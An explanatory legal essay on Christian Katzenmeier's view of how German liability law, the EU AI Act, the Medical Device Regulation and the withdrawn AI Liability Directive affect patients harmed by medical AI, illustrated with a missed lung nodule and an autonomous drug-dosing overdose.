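# Christian Katzenmeier on the EU AI Act and AI liability proposals in medicine

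## Who is Christian Katzenmeier, and why does he think patients harmed by medical AI struggle to win compensation?

Christian Katzenmeier is a law professor at the University of Cologne who writes on medical liability, the rules that decide who pays when treatment harms a patient. Since 2019 he has applied those rules to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets safety duties for AI systems according to their risk. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, would have made it easier to prove claims for harm caused by AI. Katzenmeier's view of both measures rests on his account of how German law treats injured patients.

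Katzenmeier heads Cologne's Institute for Medical Law, which opened in October 2006, according to his *Rainer Hess und das Institut für Medizinrecht der Universität zu Köln* (2012). The University of Göttingen's page *Prof. Dr. iur. Christian Katzenmeier* lists his fields as medical law, liability law, insurance law and civil procedure, and names him as an editor of the journal *Medizinrecht*. His work on AI began in that journal, with an overview of big data and robotics (2019) and an article on liability for medical AI (2021). He updated the 2021 article twice, first at length for *Die Macht der Algorithmen* (2023), edited by Grundmann, Hey and colleagues, and then in shortened form as *Haftungsrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen der Digitalisierung des Gesundheitswesens* (2024), roughly "the liability framework for digital health care". The 2024 chapter predates the final AI Act and discusses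 only the draft.

### What a patient has to show

The analysis uses four legal concepts. Fault means that the defendant acted carelessly or on purpose. Doctors are judged by the medical standard, which is what medical knowledge and experience required at the time of treatment. A product has a defect if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, whether or not anyone was careless in making it. Causation is the link between the fault or defect and the harm. The burden of proof determines who loses when a fact stays unproven. In Germany it normally lies with the person who sues, so a patient whose claim is true but unproven normally loses.

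In a hypothetical case, a hospital scans a patient's chest, and certified software for marking suspicious spots misses a lung nodule. The radiologist relies on the software and reports a clear scan. Eight months later, another doctor finds cancer. In a second hypothetical case, a system on the ward sets a patient's drug dose without a clinician approving that dose, and the patient is harmed by an overdose.

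Katzenmeier calls a system autonomous when nobody has fixed its choice in advance and even its programmer cannot reliably predict it. He wrote in both chapters that medicine hardly used such systems to act directly on patients. Instead, software almost always made suggestions that people then carried out. He classed even the Da Vinci surgical robot as merely automated. The lung scan is therefore the everyday case, but his theory is mainly about cases like the drug dose.

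### Claims against the doctor or hospital

A patient harmed by medical AI would naturally start by suing the hospital for breach of contract. Under section 630a of the German Civil Code, whoever promises treatment owes care that meets the medical standard, and section 280 entitles the patient to damages for a breach. Katzenmeier writes that anyone who treats patients with machines must therefore use equipment that matches current medical knowledge, have specialists maintain it, train on it, follow the instructions and keep checking that it works. The unpredictability of AI makes these duties considerably stricter. They still don't amount to a guarantee, because a doctor is no "technician in a doctor's coat", a phrase Katzenmeier takes from the jurist Dieter Giesen.

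Katzenmeier argues that using an autonomous system is not in itself a breach of duty. The jurist Herbert Zech disagrees and would make the system's autonomy a reason for holding its user liable. Katzenmeier replies that this is incompatible with fault-based liability, because a user who could not have recognised the system's error was not careless. But he adds that where AI is safer than human action, a doctor who does not use it may have to justify that choice.

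In the lung case, this leaves the radiologist's own reading as the main basis for a claim. If a careful radiologist would have spotted the nodule, relying on the software fell below the medical standard, and the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim. If careful colleagues would have missed it too, there was no breach. In *Fault–Based Liability for Medical Malpractice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of German and Greek law, Maroudas (2024) argues that doctors must check AI output critically as long as they make the final decision. He concedes that the opacity of the systems may limit how much checking a court can reasonably expect.

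The patient must also prove that those eight months affected her health. German courts presume that a gross treatment error caused the injury, but they do not presume this for an excusable oversight.

Section 280 presumes fault, but Maroudas explains that this gives the patient almost no help. The presumption covers only whether the doctor was to blame for a breach, and the patient must prove the breach first. Because the medical standard is objective, proving a breach nearly always shows blame as well. Lawmakers also could not sensibly presume an error whenever treatment ends badly, because nobody can fully predict how a human body will react, so a bad outcome alone is weak evidence of a mistake. Maroudas gives this reason, citing among others an essay by Katzenmeier and Christoph Jansen.

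Section 630h(1) is a more promising shortcut for the patient. When harm comes from a risk that the provider could fully control, the court presumes a treatment error, and the provider has to rebut it. Katzenmeier thinks a hospital's own dosing machine would not usually qualify. The hospital controls whether and when to use the system, but it would also have to control the system fully in the situation that went wrong, and autonomy rules that out. In his view, the presumption applies only if the provider could have avoided the failure, for example where poor maintenance caused it. His colleague Oliver Brand takes the opposite view, which would leave the hospital to rebut the presumption. The disagreement could decide the overdose patient's case, because on Katzenmeier's reading she has to find a mistake by the hospital, and there may be none.

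She may still have a claim if she was not properly informed. Section 630e requires doctors to inform patients before treatment. In a case about the surgical robot Robodoc, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that while a method is new, doctors must tell patients that it is new, that its benefit is not yet statistically established, and that it may carry unknown risks. Katzenmeier applies this rule to AI. If nobody told the overdose patient this, she can challenge the treatment for lack of valid consent, even though no one dosed her carelessly. The rule helps the lung patient less because her complaint is about a missed finding, not a procedure she never agreed to. Katzenmeier leaves open how much doctors must disclose about AI's autonomy once its use has become routine.

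### Why the machine counts as an assistant in tort but not in contract

If a nurse had carelessly set the wrong dose, the hospital would be liable. Section 278 makes a party to a contract liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform that contract. Several scholars, including Gunther Teubner, want to apply the section to autonomous systems by analogy. They argue that it would be unfair for a hospital that replaces staff with software to end up better off than one that employs people.

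Katzenmeier rejects the analogy between a machine and a human assistant because Section 278 transfers the assistant's fault to the principal, and a machine has no fault to transfer. Courts measure negligence by objective standards, but he argues that blame always keeps a personal element and that nobody can reproach software. He does not rely on the usual objection that a machine has no legal capacity and so cannot be anyone's assistant in law. In his longer chapter in the volume by Grundmann and colleagues, he concedes that this objection may be circular.

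Tort law works differently, though its general rule, section 823, adds little because a doctor's duties in tort almost coincide with the contractual ones. Under section 831, someone who appoints an assistant to a task must pay for harm that the assistant *unlawfully* causes, and by the section's wording the assistant's fault does not matter. Katzenmeier borrows a distinction from the philosophy of information, under which present systems lack responsibility in the full sense but can have accountability. In legal terms, a machine can act unlawfully without being to blame. He therefore accepts autonomous systems as machine counterparts of human assistants under section 831, as the civil-law section of the German Jurists' Congress did in 2022. A loose Roman precedent is the liability of a head of household for a slave, who also lacked legal capacity.

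The patient's claim meets the first half of section 831 but usually fails on the second. The section presumes that the principal chose or supervised the assistant badly, and the principal can disprove this. A hospital that bought certified software, kept it updated and monitored it will normally be able to do so, because it had no influence over the individual decision. The overdose claim fails here. The lung claim would fail here too, but it may not get this far, because software that only marks spots for a radiologist is a poor fit for the category of an assistant who acts.

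Some writers would instead apply section 833, which makes the keeper of an animal liable without fault. Katzenmeier also rejects this, because German courts accept liability without fault or defect only where the legislature has expressly ordered it. He thinks the comparison with the milder rule on working animals is wrong as well, because animals react by instinct while autonomous systems choose among options.

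### Claims against the manufacturer

A patient who sues the manufacturer does not have to prove fault. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which governs the safety and approval of medical devices, including software, has no special rules on manufacturer liability, so Katzenmeier turns to the general German Product Liability Act. Under that act, the manufacturer must pay when a defect in its product injures someone. A 2024 EU directive replaces the European rules behind the act.

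When Katzenmeier wrote, it was disputed whether the act covers software. The act defines a product as a movable thing, and some scholars see downloaded software as intellectual output instead. Katzenmeier would include it, because the act exists to protect people from unsafe products. The patient must then prove a defect, which is difficult in the lung case because no detector finds every nodule, so a single miss proves very little. Katzenmeier doubts that courts can usefully hold an autonomous system to human standards of care, such as those of a careful radiologist. He suggests considering a comparison with similar AI systems. If rival products miss as many nodules of this kind, the patient probably cannot prove a defect, even if a good human reader would have seen hers.

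Even if the software has a defect, such as training data with too few scans of patients like her, she still has to find it. A flawed control algorithm, a badly designed neural network or a gap in the training data takes far more work to uncover than a fault in a snapped hip implant, which an expert can examine. Hospitals also connect such systems to other systems and data sources, so the cause may lie with a company she has never heard of. She must also link the defect to her injury, even though the radiologist might have dismissed the nodule if the software had marked it.

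The manufacturer still has two defences. It is not liable if the product had no defect when it came onto the market, or if nobody could have detected the defect at that time. Many lawyers conclude that these defences cover harm caused by unforeseeable behaviour, so the maker of a dosing system that kept learning in the hospital would have a strong argument. Katzenmeier cites critics who disagree. Teubner objects that programmers built in the unpredictability on purpose, and Zech calls it a design defect. If they are right, the overdose patient has a much better case than under the prevailing reading.

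General tort law goes further, because section 823 requires a manufacturer to keep monitoring its product after sale and, if necessary, to warn users or recall it. For autonomous systems, Katzenmeier extends this duty to checking how the system learns and, where data protection law permits, the underlying data. The patient could sue on this ground if the maker of the lung software had received reports of similar misses before her scan and had not warned users. The courts also require the manufacturer to prove that it was not at fault, but it is not liable if it shows that nobody could have foreseen or avoided the failure.

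### The "liability gap"

Katzenmeier's interim conclusion is that claims against the doctor or hospital regularly fail because there was no fault. Claims against the manufacturer do not require fault, but they are hard to enforce because the patient must prove a defect and causation and then face the manufacturer's defences. Experts call this a "liability gap".

He dislikes the phrase because it suggests that every harm must come with a claim against someone, and German law has never worked that way. It starts from the maxim *casum sentit dominus*, which means that an accidental loss stays with the person who suffers it. In his account, liability law exists to set the conditions under which someone else must pay. A loss can be shifted to another party only if that party caused it unlawfully and through fault, or is responsible for a special danger. Katzenmeier reports Teubner's criticism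 that it is "fundamentally unjust" to leave victims with the new digital risks as part of life's ordinary misfortune, but he does not adopt its tone.

The patient also has less at stake than the word "gap" implies. In the chapter for Grundmann and colleagues, Katzenmeier points out that social insurance already spreads much of the loss. It pays for the further treatment, and the patient's claims pass to the insurer to that extent. The patient mainly stands to lose the rest, such as damages for pain.

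Katzenmeier's objection is sound, but it covers only half of his own result. If the dosing system failed in a way that no one could have foreseen, the overdose was an accident in the sense of the maxim, and one can defend leaving the loss where it fell. In the lung patient's case, however, someone may have trained the software badly, or the hospital may have skipped an update, and she cannot prove it. The maxim gives no reason for her to bear a loss caused by such a wrong. Maroudas focuses on this problem of proof. He accepts that there is a gap in theory, but he argues that AI mostly obscures the causes of harm without making treatment more dangerous, so the patient's real obstacle is the burden of proof and not the requirement of fault. A Greek consumer-protection rule eases that burden by requiring the doctor to disprove error once the patient has proved the service, the damage and the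 link between them, although Greek courts do not always apply the rule that way. Katzenmeier is closer to Maroudas's position than his attack on the phrase suggests, since the legal changes he wants mostly concern proof.

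## What do the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation require of clinical AI, and do they help an injured patient?

Before a hospital can use the lung software or the dosing system, the maker has to meet EU safety rules. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. The AI Act will add duties, though for most medical devices these now start only in August 2028. Both laws aim to prevent harm, and public authorities enforce them. An injured patient benefits only if a breach helps her in an ordinary claim for damages, or if the rules produce records she can obtain.

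### How medical software becomes high-risk

Software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, so classification starts with how the manufacturer describes the product. Fitness apps and programs that only store or display patient data fall outside the definition. Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation*, warns that more and more manufacturers label their products as non-medical to avoid the regulation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice limited that freedom in *ActiveTwo*. If a manufacturer restricts a product's purpose arbitrarily, the court looks at what the product objectively does. The EU Court of Justice had not yet faced a likely case of evasion when Ebers wrote.

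The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk, and Rule 11 in its Annex VIII covers software. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and class III if they could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. A missed lung cancer can be fatal, so the wording would even support class III for the lung software. Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and adjust the treatment automatically, in class III, and the dosing system may well be one.

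From class IIa upwards, a manufacturer cannot simply certify its own software. A notified body, which is an independent certification organisation that a national authority has approved, must assess the device before it goes on sale. The AI Act builds on this step. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is itself a product under one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that product needs an outside assessment. Section A of Annex I lists the Medical Device Regulation. Medical AI in class IIa or above is therefore high-risk, as Ebers explains, while class I software is not. (Annex III of the act separately lists some uses as high-risk, among them systems for triaging emergency patients.)

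The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended one part of this test. It limits the term "safety component" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer qualifies. The lung software is still high-risk because it is a device in its own right, but an AI feature that only speeds up a scanner might no longer be high-risk.

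### What makers and hospitals must do

The provider of a high-risk system, usually its manufacturer, must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. It must manage risks throughout the system's life and use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom hospitals will use the system. A provider that trained the lung software on too few patients like the one in the example could therefore be in breach. The system must log events automatically and let people oversee it, which includes overriding or stopping it and staying alert to the tendency to rely on its output too much. The remaining articles cover technical documentation, instructions for users, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

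A hospital that uses the system is a deployer, and its duties are in Article 26. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that they suit the system's purpose. The Omnibus softened Article 4, which previously required hospitals to ensure their staff's AI literacy and now requires them only to support its development.

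Much of Article 26 will be familiar to German hospitals, because Katzenmeier already derives similar duties from the treatment contract.

The duty to keep logs is newer, and the minimum period may be too short to help the patient in the lung case. A hospital must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The patient learned of her cancer eight months after the scan, and by then a hospital that kept to the minimum could have deleted the record of what the software marked. German law requires doctors to keep patient files for ten years, but a software log is not obviously part of the file.

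In the overdose case, certification bears on the manufacturer's defence that the system had no defect when it came onto the market. According to Ebers, notified bodies do not currently certify systems that keep learning in use. They require the manufacturer to freeze the software, and they reassess it whenever further learning significantly changes its safety or performance. A dosing system that kept learning on the ward would therefore probably lack a valid certificate for its changed version, and the defence would be much harder to run. Freezing the software does not remove the autonomy risk. Ebers adds that even a frozen model can produce unforeseeable results, because developers train it on examples and do not program each response.

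### One assessment for two laws

The EU wanted to spare manufacturers two separate approvals. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the notified body that examines a device under the Medical Device Regulation also checks the AI requirements in the same procedure. Article 8(2) lets the manufacturer combine the documents and tests.

The laws are harder to fit together than this suggests. Ebers points out that both apply in full and that neither has a rule for which prevails if they conflict. They define terms such as "putting into service" differently, and a class IIa device is medium risk under the Medical Device Regulation but high risk under the AI Act. More seriously, they differ on opaque systems. The Medical Device Regulation allows a manufacturer to justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, so a very accurate system might pass even if nobody can explain its results. Ebers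 finds no such balancing in the AI Act.

The Omnibus deals with part of this. It lets the Commission limit individual AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it allows manufacturers to run one quality management system for both laws. Certification bodies can apply for approval under both in a single procedure. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies approved under device law may also assess high-risk AI under certain conditions. According to the recitals, the European Union made these changes because technical standards and national assessment bodies were late and compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

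### Why a breach does not by itself lead to compensation

Katzenmeier discusses the AI Act only in two footnotes to his 2024 chapter. He writes that no special provisions govern liability for harm from AI in health care, and that the Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 would not introduce any. He finds the same gap in the Medical Device Regulation and in the German act that implements it, the *Medizinprodukterecht-Durchführungsgesetz*, so he turns to general product liability and tort law.

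His assessment concerns the draft, but it also holds for the act adopted in 2024. The final text allows anyone to complain to a supervisory authority and provides for fines, but no article entitles an injured person to damages. Recital 9 leaves existing product liability claims unchanged. The act's new rights to information mostly don't apply to these patients either. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them, but both cover only the uses in Annex III. The lung software is high-risk through Annex I, so neither article applies to it.

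The Medical Device Regulation addresses compensation more directly than Katzenmeier's summary suggests. Article 10(16) provides that people may claim compensation for damage from a defective device "in accordance with applicable Union and national law". That sentence creates no claim, which confirms his reading. The same paragraph requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk of the device and the size of the company. This helps a patient who has already won her case, because a small software company might otherwise be unable to pay her.

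Article 10(14) bears more directly on her difficulty in proving a defect. If an authority has reason to believe that a device caused damage, it must on request help the patient obtain the documents that demonstrate the device's conformity. Her health insurer can also ask, which is useful in Germany because part of her claim passes to the insurer. But the patient first has to persuade the authority that the device may have caused her injury, and she may need the documents to do that. Trade secrets can also prevent disclosure, and the authority may refuse if courts ordinarily deal with such disclosure in legal proceedings. The documents describe the product in general, so they might reveal a gap in the training data but would not record what happened during her scan.

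Katzenmeier's chapter does not discuss either paragraph. His finding that the regulation contains no special liability rules still holds, because neither paragraph changes who is liable or who bears the burden of proof. Article 10(14) may, however, make a defect easier to prove.

A breach of these safety duties can also matter in an ordinary lawsuit, for example as evidence of carelessness. In describing what a careful hospital does, Katzenmeier refers to the jurist Gerald Spindler's work on the duties of device operators under a German ordinance. Article 26 could be used in the same way. If the instructions for the lung software told radiologists to read every scan themselves before looking at the marks, and the hospital let them skip this step, the patient could point to a specific lapse. She would still have to show that a proper reading would have found the nodule.

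An injured patient might also have a claim under section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which makes a person liable for culpably breaching a statute meant to protect others. The lawyer Malte Grützmacher, writing in the journal *Computer und Recht* in 2021, saw the draft AI Act as a possible new statute of this kind. German case law on medical devices gives this view some support. In a 2020 judgment on defective breast implants, the Federal Court of Justice treated the older rules on notified bodies as protecting patients in this sense, so a certification body could in principle be liable to them. Courts would have to decide separately whether each duty in the AI Act is protective, because a duty to use representative training data plainly serves patients' safety, while a duty to register a product may not.

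Under section 823(2), the patient would not have to argue about what a careful manufacturer should have done, because the safety rules already describe it. She would still have to prove the breach and that it caused her injury, which is where she most needs help. The safety rules can also work against her, because a hospital that complied with Article 26 of the AI Act can more easily defeat her claim under section 831 by showing that it chose and supervised its machine assistant properly.

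### Will medical devices stay under the AI Act?

None of the AI Act's high-risk duties yet applies to these devices. The duties were to start in August 2027, but the Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026 and now in force, moved the date for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that this category includes most AI-enabled medical devices. For the separate uses in Annex III, the date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the act's transitional rule, the duties apply to systems already on the market by the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A patient harmed in the next year and a half could not rely on Article 26, and hospitals may use older software outside these rules for years after that.

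The duties in their present form may never apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) proposed reforming the Medical Device Regulation and, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported, moving devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. For Section B products, the amended Article 2(2), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), limits the Act mainly to the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some closing articles. The list omits Articles 9 to 15 and Article 26. The lung software would still be classified as high-risk, but the duties would have to come from device law.

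Parliament tried to make this change sooner. On 26 March 2026 it voted to move every law in Section A to Section B as part of the Omnibus. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus" on AI* describes this plan as making device law the main route to approval. Negotiators dropped it for medical devices in the deal of 7 May, though machinery did move to Section B. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe attributed the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany and regretted that devices had not received one. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

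The Commission's separate proposal is still going through the legislature. The Council of the European Union's progress report of 5 June, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that several governments support limiting the AI Act's application to devices, but that the governments had not agreed a common position. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text when it voted on 3 December, and that the full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027. For now, devices remain in Section A and the 2028 date stands.

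Supporters of the move mainly want to end the overlap, and the contradictions that Ebers found give them a reasonable case. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that notified bodies already specialise in medical devices and should check the AI requirements within the existing device assessment. It insists on keeping human oversight, data governance and logging. Gilbert, an expert whom Medical Device Network interviewed before the May deal, also welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition".

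Opponents doubt that the move would preserve all the safeguards. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warns of fragmented standards and legal uncertainty, which it argues could slow the adoption of medical AI because hospitals and patients need to trust it first. In response to the committee vote, TÜV-Verband, the German association of technical inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from certifying devices, and MedTech Europe's members would save money on compliance, so both associations have a financial interest in the outcome.

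It matters little to an injured patient which law contains a duty, as long as the duty exists. The EU's treatment of machinery suggests what might be lost. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the Commission to write the AI Act's technical requirements into machinery law, along with its rules on quality management, the provider's logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These are all duties of the manufacturer, and Article 26 is not among them. For medical devices, the Council of the European Union mentions only powers for the Commission to set AI requirements, and some governments want to add to them. If the EU followed the machinery model, the lung patient could still point to written rules on training data. But in a claim against the hospital, she would lose Article 26's rules on staff oversight and keeping logs, and would have to rely on existing German law.

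## What would the AI Liability Directive have changed for patients, and how did Katzenmeier judge it?

The AI Act obliges makers and hospitals to keep records but gives an injured patient no right to see them. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive, COM(2022) 496, that would have let courts order disclosure and made one part of causation easier to prove. It covered only fault-based claims outside contract, which in Germany means tort claims, mainly under section 823 of the Civil Code. That limit would have mattered little to patients, because a doctor's duties in tort and contract are almost the same and a patient can sue on both grounds at once.

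The Commission deliberately kept its proposal modest, choosing presumptions that a defendant could disprove. In its consultation, consumer groups and academics had strongly supported liability without fault, coupled with compulsory insurance. Most businesses called that disproportionate and also warned against shifting the whole burden of proof to the defendant. The Commission left liability without fault to a review five years after the deadline for national governments to adopt the rules.

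### Article 3: getting hold of the evidence

Article 3 would have let a patient ask a court for evidence before suing anyone. She would first have had to ask the provider or the user (the proposal's word for the deployer, here the hospital) and be refused, and then give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. The court could then have ordered disclosure of relevant evidence about the specific high-risk system she suspected of harming her. Once she had sued, the court could also have ordered disclosure from a company she was not suing, but only after she had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. Her heirs could have used the same procedure, and so could a health insurer that had taken over part of her claim.

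The court could have ordered disclosure only of what was necessary and proportionate. The lung patient might have obtained the records showing how many patients like her were in the training data, but probably not the whole data set. Trade secrets would not have automatically blocked disclosure. The judge would have had to weigh the maker's interest in secrecy against the patient's interest in proving her case, and could have limited who read the documents or attended the hearing.

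If a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. A maker that withheld its training records would therefore have had to show that its data met the AI Act's quality rules. The presumption would have applied only to defendants in a pending lawsuit, so a hospital that merely turned down a patient's own request would not have faced it.

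Article 3 would have covered only evidence that still existed. In the lung case, the hospital could lawfully have deleted its logs by the time the patient learned of her cancer. An order to preserve evidence would have come too late, because only someone who had already sued could request one. Article 3 would have helped her more with the maker's general records than with the record of her own scan.

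### Article 4: linking the fault to the output

Harm from AI often happens in two stages. First, a mistake, such as training software on too few scans, leads the system to produce a wrong output or miss something. Then the output harms the patient. Article 4 of the directive would have let a court presume that the mistake led to the output. The patient would still have had to prove that the output harmed her. She would also have had to prove the mistake, unless the court already presumed it because the defendant had disobeyed a disclosure order. ZWP online, a German trade publication for dentists, described how one such refusal could set off a "chain reaction" in which the court presumed both the mistake and its link to the output.

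Not every mistake counted. The defendant had to have breached a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred, so a failure to file documents with an authority was not enough. Against the provider of a high-risk system, the patient had to show one of five breaches of the AI Act:

- training, validation or test data below the required quality
- a design that was not transparent enough for users
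- a design that did not allow effective human oversight
- inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity
- failure to correct, withdraw or recall a faulty system immediately

A patient claiming against a hospital could rely on its failure to follow the instructions, to monitor the system or to suspend its use when necessary. She could also rely on the hospital having fed the system data that did not suit its purpose. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, also allowed her to rely on other duties of care in national law, which in Germany would include the medical standard.

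It also had to be "reasonably likely" in the circumstances that the breach had influenced the output. The Commission's example was a system that caused damage while being used outside its permitted area of operation.

For a high-risk system, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the patient could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. This gave makers a reason to document their systems well and disclose the documents. For other AI systems, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. In every case, the defendant could still defeat the presumption, for example by proving that its mistake could not have caused the harm.

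Article 4 could have helped the patient in the overdose case. Suppose the instructions required nurses to compare the dosing system's readings with a laboratory test every few hours, and nobody did. The patient could prove the breach from the ward's records. If it was reasonably likely that the system kept dosing on a false reading because of the missed checks, the court would presume that link, but she would still have to prove that the overdose injured her. If the hospital and the maker had both done everything required and the system still chose a dose that nobody could have foreseen, the presumption would not have applied because nobody was at fault, and the patient would have borne the autonomy risk.

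The lung patient would have had more to prove, even after showing that the training data included too few people like her. The court could have presumed that this gap made the software miss the nodule. But she would still have had to prove that the radiologist would have acted if the software had marked the nodule, and that treatment eight months earlier would have spared her some harm.

### Recital 15 and clinical decision support

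The directive might not have covered the lung patient's case. According to recital 15, it did not need to cover damage from a human assessment followed by a human act or omission, where the AI system "only provided information or advice". The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a person, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI.

That fairly describes clinical decision support. The radiologist considers the software's marks and then writes the report. Read literally, the directive would therefore have excluded most of the clinical AI in use when Katzenmeier wrote and covered mainly rare cases like the dosing system.

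The Commission's reasoning works for a claim against the radiologist, where the court asks whether a careful reader would have seen the nodule. It works badly for a claim against the maker, because the patient has to explain how the software behaved to prove that poor training data caused the miss, and a doctor's later reading of the scan does not make that easier. Recital 15 made no exception for this kind of claim.

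Courts might have read the recital narrowly. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not bind like its articles, and Article 2 of the proposal referred simply to damage caused by an output or by a missing output. A patient could have argued that a radiologist who looks only at the marked spots has not assessed the rest of the scan. The recital would not have applied if a hospital let software clear normal scans without a human reading them. The Commission could have settled the point when its staff adapted the text to the final AI Act. The July 2024 version, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), kept the exclusion and only replaced "user" with "deployer".

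### Katzenmeier's view of the proposal

Katzenmeier deals with the directive almost entirely in footnotes. His main finding is that it contains no new basis for liability, as the Commission's recitals confirm. A claim that failed under German law because nobody was at fault would have failed under the directive too. His idea of treating an autonomous system as a machine assistant would not have changed that. Article 4 covered the fault of persons for whom the defendant is responsible, but in his account a machine cannot be at fault.

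Katzenmeier supports making causation easier to prove. He argues for this when discussing the manufacturer's liability, and cites the Commission's product liability proposal, a resolution of the 2022 German Jurists' Congress, and Article 4 as the corresponding change to general liability law. He does not examine Article 4's conditions, so the citation shows that he agreed with its direction, but not that he endorsed its text.

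His reason is that AI systems constantly exchange data with other systems and sources that third parties control, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened or identify who is responsible. The patient has no influence over how these connections are set up or what they do. Katzenmeier is therefore not convinced that she should bear the risk that nobody can establish what happened.

The argument is persuasive, but Article 4 would have answered only part of it. Suppose the dosing system took its readings from another company's patient monitor. The overdose patient would have had to choose a defendant and prove a breach by that defendant before the presumption could help her. If she chose the maker of the dosing system and the monitor turned out to be the cause, that company could have rebutted the presumption. She first needed to find out which company to sue, and the Commission gave this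 as one purpose of disclosure under Article 3. Katzenmeier's 2024 chapter does not discuss recital 15 or the disclosure duties, although the duties fit his networking argument better than Article 4, which he cites.

In a 2021 essay, he and Tobias Voigt also argued that, even without a directive, courts could already borrow a presumption from section 84(2) of the German Medicinal Products Act. Under that section, courts presume that a drug caused the harm if it was capable of doing so in the circumstances of the case. Applied to AI, the presumption could cover whether the AI caused the harm, which Article 4 left for the patient to prove.

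### Wagner's criticism, and a case for the presumption

For criticism of the directive, Katzenmeier refers readers to Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin. Wagner's objections are available in English in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (Wagner 2022). Wagner doubts that Europe needed a second directive, because the Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive on the same day, with its own disclosure rules and presumptions. What the AI Liability Directive calls a "provider" is a "manufacturer" in the Product Liability Directive. Wagner concludes that in claims against manufacturers for personal injury, the AI Liability Directive "will play no role at all". It would matter mainly for damage to commercial property, violations of personality rights and purely financial losses, which are not what injured patients usually complain of.

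Wagner also expects little from it in claims against users. Users have hardly any say in the decisions that make a digital product safe, so their duties amount to handling the product properly. But he thinks the presumption would help injured people enforce the AI Act's rules if courts treated those rules as protective under section 823(2).

Wagner's typical user is the passenger in a self-driving car. A hospital has far more influence than a passenger, because it chooses the patients and the input data, trains the staff and decides who checks the results. But recital 15 weakens this objection to Wagner because it excludes cases where doctors make the final decision, which is where hospitals have most influence. Wagner's point that users have few duties is much stronger where the system acts alone. The directive would have helped in some hospital cases, such as the missed checks on the ward,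 but not many.

The Freiburg think tank cep judged Article 4 more favourably. Its 2024 analysis, *KI-Haftung*, calls the presumption appropriate because AI systems are complex and opaque, and considers its conditions suitable for putting the two sides on an equal footing. It objects to Article 3, under which only the defendant could be made to disclose evidence. The English summary, *AI Liability*, adds that many member states have no such disclosure duties and that a defendant would find it very hard to show that the presumption should not apply. The complaint about one-sided disclosure is weak in medical cases, because the hospital and the maker hold nearly all the technical evidence, and the hospital's file on the patient already contains most of what she could disclose.

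### Why Katzenmeier rejects "more likely than not"

In a written statement for the Bundestag health committee's hearing on 25 March 2026, Katzenmeier (2026) opposed another way of helping patients prove causation, a lower standard of proof in malpractice cases. This was the central demand of the Green parliamentary group's motion to reform Germany's patients' rights law. The statement does not mention AI.

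German judges must normally be convinced that a fact is true. They do not need scientific certainty, but they must be sure enough for practical purposes to set their doubts aside. Supporters of the reform want patients to have to prove only that the doctor's error more likely than not caused the injury. German courts already apply a lower standard of proof to the further consequences of an injury, but only after the patient has fully proved that the error caused the injury itself.

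Katzenmeier first objects on practical grounds that courts can usually estimate probabilities only roughly, and that percentages give these guesses a false precision. A change from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent would decide the whole case. It would also seem unfair to make a doctor pay full damages on a probability just above one half, so the logical next step would be to award damages in proportion to the probability. He rejects that too, because nearly all patients would then lose part of their compensation, even those with very strong evidence.

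He also objects on principle that if doctors had to pay for harm they only probably caused, liability law would begin to compensate people for exposure to risk, which he regards as a task for social insurance. He warns that higher insurance premiums could endanger care in fields such as obstetrics.

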